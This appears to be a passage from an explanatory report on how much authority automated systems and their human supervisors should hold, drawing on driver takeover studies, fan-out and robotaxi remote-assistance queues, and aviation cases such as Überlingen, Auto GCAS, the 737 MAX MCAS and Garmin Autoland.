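Most drivers need less than ten seconds to touch the controls, but some of the unhurried drivers in Southampton took longer. The regulation also partly allows for the delay between touching the controls and regaining control. If the driver responds to a demand to take over just by holding the wheel, the system may not switch off until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road.

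The fallback extends the time a driver has to respond more than any warning could. A driver who misses the deadline would crash without it, but with it the car stops, and the driver's response time mostly determines how much inconvenience results. Stopping is also risky, particularly in a motorway lane, and the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place. The approach also requires a safe state to fall back to. A small drone may be able to hover or land, but an airliner would need a fallback system that can continue the flight.

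Regulation 157 remains in use, though it will probably not be the only route to approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), a UN working party agreed in January 2026 to put an amendment to a vote in June. The amendment would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a new, broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, and the two regulations would then exist side by side. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still gives Regulation 157 as the standard for approving these cars.

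Few drivers have a Level 3 car. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, updated in July 2026, reports that Level 3 has been available in select passenger vehicles since 2021. It adds that there is no standard way to evaluate the safety of cars at Levels 2 to 4, and that comparisons of Levels 2 and 3 with ordinary driving have given mixed results.

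### Pilots taken by surprise

Measurements from aviation are scarcer and suggest longer delays. In an experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, light-aircraft pilots took up to 37 seconds to respond when their autopilot disconnected. The response was a single button press, so the pilots spent nearly all of that time noticing, understanding and deciding.

Unlike drivers who get a takeover request, these pilots weren't told what to do and had to work out for themselves what had changed. But they were expecting something unusual. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster, so a pilot with no reason to expect trouble might be slower still. Airline pilots might do better, since they have more experience with automation.

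Some people never respond, and average response times can hide this. Zhang and colleagues note that studies leave out drivers who did not react, which makes the average look better than it should. In the 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 18% of autopilot failures. An average response time for the failures they caught would have made the result look much safer.

In the 26 seconds before the Washington collision, the controller had to notice the alert, understand it and speak, and then a crew had to listen, understand and turn. If the controller had taken five seconds to decide on an instruction and five to say it, and the crew five to respond, the aircraft would have had about 11 seconds to move apart. On those guesses, 26 seconds was probably enough for an immediate instruction to turn or climb. The controller used part of that time to ask the crew whether they could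 see the jet, which did not change either aircraft's course.

### Ten seconds for two supervisors

Suppose a delivery drone is descending to a landing pad when a van pulls onto the pad. An alert gives the supervisor ten seconds to order the drone to climb before it hits the van. That can be ample time for a supervisor who has been watching the landing, but too short for one who has been dealing with a different drone.

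| Step after the alert | Watching this landing | Busy with another drone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Understand the situation | 1 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 1 s | 2 s |
| Press the button | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone stops descending and climbs clear | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 6 s | 13.5 s |

The first supervisor has four seconds to spare, and the second is three and a half seconds late. A louder alarm wouldn't save the second supervisor. Even with no delay in noticing the alert, and a decision as quick as the first supervisor's, the total would be 10.5 seconds. Most of the lost time goes on finding out which drone is in trouble, where it is and what is underneath it. (A supervisor far from the drone may also have to wait for the video and the radio link.)

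An alert with a picture of the van might cut the time for understanding from six seconds to two. The total would then be 9.5 seconds, just enough if nothing else goes wrong. It would be safer for the drone to stop descending automatically when it raises the alert and hover until the supervisor answers. The supervisor would then have as long as the battery allows, and a false alarm would cause a short delay instead of an abandoned delivery.

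## How does each mode change workload?

Automation can reduce a person's overall work and still make the remaining work harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued this about industrial plants. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually also has to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation.

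When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge argues that the operator should then be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite. Manual skills fade without practice, so a former expert may overcorrect and set the process swinging, then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own actions caused the swings. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who responds to an alarm has no such preparation.

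Watching an automated process is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, apparently because they preferred the extra work to having nothing to do.

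### Where the work goes

Average workload can be misleading. The 300 four-second checks in the earlier example would keep a pilot with full authority busy for about 17% of a two-hour flight. A supervisor with upon-alerting authority might only have to handle one three-minute emergency, which is 2.5% of the flight. But that emergency may take all of the supervisor's attention, and a second aircraft that raises an alert during it would have to wait.

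Under full authority, checking can take more effort than the automation saves. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. A computer may also decide too quickly, and use too much information, for anyone to follow, so the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge proposes making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. People can also reduce their workload by checking less, as many did in the experiments on full authority.

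Partial authority replaces some of the checking with coordination. The pilot has to track the system's decisions and who holds which task, and respond to the system's proposals. Partially automated driving is a rough comparison, since the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Sharing a task therefore may not halve a person's workload.

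Upon-alerting authority removes most routine work but leaves operators to handle emergencies, and it shifts some work into training. Bainbridge suggests that when a failure develops fairly quickly, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. Operators who deal with alarms every day get this practice in their normal work, so the most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most operator training. Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift.

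### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's paper gives reasons and examples but doesn't measure the effect. The best-known attempt to measure it is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), and three of them had carried out the 2014 work with Huiyang Li. Each experiment in the meta-analysis compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine performs more of the functions from sensing to action, or performs them with less human involvement.

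The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
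| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The reduction in workload was the weakest of the four results. As automation increased, workload fell in six of the 12 experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

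The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose the action. The correlation there was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This result rests on very few experiments, and it does little to help choose between modes of authority, since every system from Level 2A upwards already selects or carries out actions. If the result is right, a pilot with full authority over an automatic landing is already exposed to much of the risk of performing worse after a failure.

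All but four of the 18 experiments used students, so it was unclear whether the effect would appear among professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what was predicted. The expected changes in workload and in performance after failures did not appear.

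Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation, a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, kept working throughout. The failure was in a valve in the plant, and working automation would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. The study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, whereas someone dealing with a failure needs to know the current readings. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the predicted trade-off.

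In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and still concluded that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results may not predict performance in a control room at all.

 

The objection about the valve is the strongest because it separates two situations a supervisor may face. If a drone's motor fails while its AI works normally, more automation may well help. If the AI mistakes a lorry's roof for a landing pad, the supervisor loses the AI's help and also has to correct its error. The nuclear study is evidence about the first situation, and the meta-analysis is evidence about the second.

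It is also unclear whether either result would weaken, grow or change with generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that the classic effects were found in trained operators working on bounded tasks, while generative AI automates all four functions at once for people with no training.

### How many systems can one person oversee?

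If a system rarely needs help, it is tempting to give its supervisor more of them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. The usual estimate is:

*fan-out = (time a system runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1*

If a drone can run for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The supervisor spends a minute on each of ten drones and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

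This works only if the drones take turns perfectly. Suppose instead that they need help at random times, and that both the running times and the interventions vary around the same averages. Standard queueing theory then gives these results for one supervisor:

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
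| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |

With ten drones, about a quarter of the fleet is waiting for help or receiving it at any moment. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold would limit this supervisor to about seven drones, or fewer if a one-minute wait is dangerous.

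Cummings and Mitchell correct the estimate by adding waiting time to the time each intervention takes. In the example, an average wait of half a minute lowers the fan-out from 10 to 7, and one of two minutes lowers it to 4. They regard even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

In a study of how long drones waited for human help, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a combat mission. Waits averaged 82 seconds when the person was still working out the drone's problem, 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed that the drone needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

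Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of decision support. The drop was 36% for a veto design, in which the system armed and fired weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Another version, meant to reduce workload, highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

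Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact figures won't transfer to real operations. Good alerts are still worth wanting because a large share of problems went unnoticed. However, alerts would not shorten the queue, and false alarms would lengthen it.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person manages. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can cope alone from how long the person thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the number of robots a person manages falls below what the robots would allow. For example, a supervisor who checks a drone every three minutes gains little from its ability to run alone for nine.

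### Robotaxis and the shared queue

Robotaxi companies already use small teams to support large fleets. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The agents answer specific requests rather than watching the cars. A car can reject their advice, so they have less authority than EASA's end user, who can override the system, but their work arrives in much the same way.

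The fan-out formula implies that one agent can support 43 cars only if each car runs unattended for 42 times as long as the agent takes to answer a request. If an answer takes 20 seconds, each car must run unattended for 14 minutes, or longer if the agent is to have any slack. Outsiders can't check whether the cars manage this. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often people assist their vehicles. Waymo told the senator in a letter that advice arrives within seconds on average and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

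Waymo's agents work as a pool, and each request goes to any available agent with the right training. A car has to wait only when all the suitable agents are busy, which is much less likely than one particular supervisor being busy. Pooling also gives agents a steadier flow of work. But an agent knows nothing about a car's situation until the request arrives. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The report doesn't establish why the agent was wrong.

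A pool of agents offers little protection against overload when many cars need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

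A backlog can build quickly. If 70 agents each take 20 seconds per request, they can answer 210 requests a minute. If 300 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 cars are waiting and a new request takes over four minutes to reach an agent. These aren't Waymo's figures, but any team staffed for ordinary demand can fall behind in the same way when requests surge.

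Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free them in a particular order. Agents who treat each request separately could miss the need for that order.

The companies also rely on a safe fallback. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This protects the truck when an answer is slow, but a fallback that is harmless for one vehicle can block a street when dozens use it at once, as happened in San Francisco.

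Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while Tesla's letter describes shifts with about 7.5 hours of active work, in which agents monitor a queue of help requests. Both are far longer than the half hour that Bainbridge says people can watch for rare events. The comparison is a little unfair because a queue alerts agents to each request, so they don't have to spot it themselves. The comparison would matter more if requests became so rare that agents spent most of a shift waiting.

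### Drone fleets and smaller airline crews

Regulators can limit a supervisor's workload by limiting how many aircraft one person oversees. Under the US rules for small drones, written in 2016, a remote pilot needs a waiver to take charge of more than one at a time. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules that would let one person oversee several highly automated drones flying beyond the operator's sight.

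A fixed limit on drones per supervisor is easy to enforce, but the right number depends on how often the drones need help and whether they need it at the same time. A sudden storm could affect every drone over a town. If 20 drones each needed a minute of one supervisor's time, the last would wait 19 minutes, and its battery might run out first. Even if the drones rarely needed help in good weather, such a fleet would be safe only if they could land by themselves.

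Airlines face the same problem with fewer aircraft and higher stakes. EASA commissioned a study of flights on which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The study, completed in 2025, concluded that such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as those with two pilots on duty. Its concerns included fatigue, boredom, the loss of cross-checking, and grogginess after waking.

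Much of the second pilot's value during cruise lies in being ready for a sudden peak in workload, even though that pilot may seem to have little to do when the flight is quiet. A resting pilot called back to the cockpit would have to wake up, reach the controls and understand the problem, while the pilot still there flew the aircraft, dealt with the failure and explained it. A virtual co-pilot such as Proxima would have to take on enough of the lone pilot's work to make up for the effort of coordinating with it.

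## Should a system ever overrule the person?

If the only pilot on board faints, a virtual co-pilot can't wait for instructions. If the pilot is awake but descending towards a hillside, it is less obvious what the system should do. EASA's three modes set out how far the end user can control the system, but they give much less guidance on when the system may act without or against the end user's input.

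Acting without the person's input is easier to justify than acting against it, because the person has made no decision for the system to overrule. When a system acts against the person's input, its designers decided in advance, perhaps years earlier, that it should overrule the judgement of the person on the spot. Designers also have to choose between hard protection, which the person can't undo, and soft protection, which the person can.

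### Why the person should have the last word, and why not

The usual argument for giving humans final authority is that designers can't foresee everything. For example, a pilot may smell smoke while a system that can't detect it keeps to a plan that no longer makes sense. A design fault also affects every copy of a system, whereas one pilot's mistake usually affects one aircraft.

Another argument is that the pilot in command has to answer for the flight, and it would be unfair to hold pilots to account for a manoeuvre they couldn't stop. Anna Dietrich, a certification specialist interviewed by The Air Current, says that accountability "can only reside with a human actor" or an organisation made up of people.

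Design advice also often favors deferring to people. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) reviews 120 articles and offers 14 rules of thumb, including "defer to people" and using the "minimum viable technology assertiveness". Practitioners tried the rules on real designs and helped revise the rules. This tested whether designers can use them, but not whether deferring to people improves safety.

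Both arguments assume the person can decide in time. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. A warning would have helped some of them, but a driver may reasonably ignore a correct warning because the danger is out of sight.

Experiments with drivers suggest that both kinds of protection have drawbacks. Hard protection prevented collisions, but some drivers wouldn't accept it, mainly because the car did the opposite of what they intended. Soft protection can fail when drivers misunderstand why the car intervened and override it.

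The argument from unforeseen situations is strongest when the right action depends on facts the system may lack, and much weaker when the designers anticipated the specific danger, such as rising ground straight ahead.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that locates nearby aircraft from their radio replies. If it predicts a collision, it issues an advisory to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so the pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre.

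Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
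| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent; the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, so both crews descended.

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Because of maintenance, his radar screens no longer displayed conflict alerts, and he didn't know this. A working display would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision.

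The controller's order came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concluded that it would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS advisories would presumably have prevented the collision too, if both crews had followed them. The collision happened because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

The rules did not settle which should prevail. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

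A consistent rule to obey the controller would not have been enough. The Boeing's crew had no order from him, so they would still have followed TCAS and descended. The controller couldn't allow for this because TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground. A rule to obey TCAS gives both crews compatible instructions.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advisories whatever the controller says, unless it is too dangerous to comply. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that TCAS takes priority over air traffic control.

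TCAS therefore overrules the controller, but only through a rule that pilots have to carry out. Because pilots keep the controls and can refuse, they can use good judgement but can also repeat the mistake made at Überlingen. Airbus has since developed an autopilot function that flies the advisory by itself.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Auto GCAS, which steers a fighter jet away from the ground, goes further than TCAS because it takes the controls. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard enough, it flies the recovery, then returns control once the terrain ahead is no longer a threat. According to Defence Blog, it works whether the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, and the pilot can override it. The override makes Auto GCAS a form of soft protection.

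On 5 May 2016 a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system took over and rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot survived. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

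Each of these saves is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, though there is little doubt about the outcome when an unconscious pilot is in a diving aircraft. A count of saves also leaves out any occasions when the system failed or intervened needlessly. AFRL states that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98% is a developer's estimate.

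Auto GCAS suits this task partly because the danger is easy to define. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pilots almost never intend to hit it. The intervention is also brief. The system acts only after a warning has failed, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose can usually pull up before it intervenes. Similarly, a Japanese government task force wanted emergency braking in cars to start as late as possible so that it wouldn't interfere with the driver's actions.

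### Pilots against the trim on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing added it because the new aircraft's larger engines changed its handling when the nose was high. MCAS acted when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle.

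On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down shortly after take-off. The captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on the control column, which interrupted MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, this happened more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

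Two switches gave the pilots a lasting override by cutting off the electric trim altogether, and with it MCAS. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the nose-down trim and high speed made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They appear from the flight data to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

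Only one of the three crews who met the MCAS fault in service survived, and that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit. Some people blamed the other two crews, since the earlier flight had shown that the fault was survivable. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first accident. MCAS also disabled a safeguard familiar from earlier 737s, on which pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down.

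The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise unintended MCAS activation and respond correctly. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure that triggered MCAS and set off other cockpit warnings. The tests therefore showed that pilots could counter MCAS, but not that they could work out what was wrong while handling the failure's other effects.

MCAS fits neither hard nor soft protection well. The pilots could stop it briefly with one set of switches or permanently with another, but they would naturally reach for the first. The revised version, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it with the column alone.

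MCAS was flawed because it acted on weak evidence and kept acting after the pilots had opposed it. Without the accidents, it might have looked like a modest handling aid. Auto GCAS is more forceful, but it intervenes once for a clear danger and then returns control to the pilots.

### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot can't fly at all. Garmin developed it with a 1999 accident in mind. A Learjet had lost cabin pressure and flown on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, or if the pilot doesn't interact with the aircraft for a certain time. Autoland then picks an airport, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

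Garmin's Emergency Autoland had its first real emergency on 20 December 2025, and neither pilot was incapacitated. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a King Air carrying only its two pilots lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. The operator says they chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed, and that they were ready to take over if anything went wrong. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

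The pilots could take back control from Autoland, but only by giving up everything it was doing for them, which the operator called "all-or-nothing". While it was on, a pilot was heard saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Meanwhile, the system announced "pilot incapacitation", and the tower controller treated the aircraft as unable to use its radio. The Air Current adds that Autoland can't go around, which the flight manual supplement doesn't mention.

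These restrictions make sense if nobody on board can fly. Garmin designed the touchscreen to keep frightened passengers away from the flight controls and the button that disconnects the autopilot. The same assumption let Garmin certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system. Even a moderately reliable system greatly improves everyone's chances if the pilots are unconscious, but the case for a lower standard is weaker if they are awake, because the system should then be compared with how well they would land the aircraft themselves.

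Autoland may still have been the pilots' safest option in those conditions, and they were free to stop it. But the system is approved only for emergencies caused by incapacitation, and Garmin says it is learning from the event.

A single landing is also weak evidence of reliability. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that more than 2,500 aircraft now have the system, but only one real-world activation has been recorded.

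The system responded to low cabin pressure, which suggests that pilots may be unconscious but doesn't prove it. One way to check is to see whether they respond to a warning. Airbus planned an emergency-descent system for its A350 that would warn the crew first and descend only if they neither cancelled the warning nor took control. But a conscious pilot struggling with an oxygen mask may also fail to respond.

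### Alerting people to their own poor decisions

EASA does not let a collaborating system take control from a pilot who makes a mistake. Under objective HF-07, the system should detect when the end user makes poor decisions in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist them. EASA notes that people can normally correct an imperfect decision with later ones, but in an emergency they may decide hurriedly and not get the chance.

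The system would first have to recognise that time is short, for example from the phase of flight, how quickly the pilot is operating the controls, or stress in the pilot's voice. It would then suggest a better option, as it does in normal operations when the pilot's strategy is suboptimal, but briefly and early enough for the pilot to act on it.

EASA says a decision can be judged only against the operational goals and the information the person had. This is fair to the person, but it complicates the system's job, because a reasonable decision can still be disastrous if the person lacks a crucial fact. The Tupolev's pilot in command was obeying a controller who seemed to know where both aircraft were. TCAS called for a climb without giving a reason. A message that the Boeing was also descending might have changed his mind, although there was little time to take it in. In such cases, a system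 may help more by supplying the missing fact than by repeating its instruction.

HF-07 works only if the person still has time to respond, so it can't replace Auto GCAS in the last seconds before impact. It better suits decisions such as where to divert with a failing engine, which may have several defensible answers and where the pilot may have information the system lacks. An aircraft could have both a co-pilot system that challenges the pilot's plan and a separate system that takes the controls only when a crash is imminent.

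### What changes with machine learning

The systems in these four cases are conventional automation. Engineers wrote the rules these systems follow, so they can check what each rule would do if a sensor failed, although Boeing's failure with MCAS shows that they may still ask the wrong questions.

The lessons about dividing control apply equally to machine learning. A learned system also needs good evidence before it takes over, a clear rule about whose instruction prevails, and an override that the person can find and that stays in effect. But the safety records of systems such as Auto GCAS don't show that a learned system would be safe. Auto GCAS detects one well-defined danger, whereas a neural network that judges whether a pilot is making a mistake has a much vaguer task. The network may also give wrong answers with high confidence in conditions that its developers never thought to test.

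Testing alone can't easily make up for this. Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS flew 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 560. That is useful evidence when engineers can also analyse the rules behind each recovery. When they can't inspect a network's reasoning in the same way, the case for its safety depends much more on the tests, and 1 in 560 would be a poor rate for a system that might take control from a competent pilot.

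Developers could therefore have a learned system flag a possible problem and let a simpler rule decide whether to take control. For example, a camera system might detect that the pilot's eyes have closed, but the aircraft would take over only if the pilot also failed to answer a prompt. A system that can safely wait could instead ask the person about an order that looks dangerous and leave the final decision to them, just as the drone hovers above a blocked landing pad until its supervisor answers.

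## How do the three modes compare on the same task?

Choosing between the modes requires weighing missed errors, needless interventions and people's time against one another. The simplest version of this calculation compares one person with one machine.

### Choosing a person or a machine by expected cost

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a human or automation should detect failures. It uses the chance that a failure has occurred, each party's rates of misses and false alarms, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

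The rule takes only a little algebra to derive. Let *p* be the chance of a failure, *M* the extra cost of missing one and *F* the extra cost of a false alarm. A party that misses a share *m* of failures and raises false alarms in a share *f* of normal cases has an expected cost per case of:

*pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

The machine should have the task if its expected cost is lower than the person's, which means:

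*pM* × (person's *m* − machine's *m*) > (1 − *p*)*F* × (machine's *f* − person's *f*)

The left side is the saving from fewer misses, and the right side is the cost of more false alarms.

Suppose a person misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of normal cases, while a machine misses 5% and raises false alarms in 6%. If one case in 100 is a failure, then over 10,000 cases the machine misses 15 fewer failures but raises 495 more false alarms. The machine is better only if a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure, a miss must be more than 333 times as bad.

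Sometimes the costs and probabilities are so lopsided that the operator's opinion shouldn't affect the decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes a case where an alert indicates to a control-room operator that a milk container is empty. The operator can start cleaning it immediately or inspect it first. Inspecting an empty container costs 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator agrees with the alert, the container is empty with probability 0.99997, so inspecting costs about 750 shekels on average and cleaning immediately costs about 0.15. The alert is so reliable that even an operator who thinks the container still holds milk should start cleaning, because overriding the alert would cost more on average.

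The criterion is less useful when a person and a machine work together, as they do in all three of EASA's modes. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an automated monitor that alerts a person who tends to make some of the same mistakes. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to whatever works best for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting isn't best for the pair, because the right threshold also depends on the person's workload and monitoring strategy. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the result, the pair may outperform the person alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

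### When the best decision-maker changes within seconds

The criterion also leaves out time, which can matter more than accuracy. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, showed this for an engine failure during take-off. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates for each take-off. The pilot should stop if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

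The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), pilots have only a second or two to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start to close the throttles. In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may misjudge it because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The pilot may also hesitate. The consequences of a wrong or late decision vary with the situation.

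Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and found that the best holder of authority depends on the aircraft's speed:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate.
- At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

In the original 2000 paper, Inagaki concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. As the aircraft accelerates, the pilot runs out of time to use their judgement, although neither party's judgement gets better or worse.

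In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, trading authority between the pilot and the computer led to more accurate decisions than improving the display and leaving the decision to the pilot throughout. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. The improved display, which Inagaki proposed, shows "Go" or "Abort" instead.

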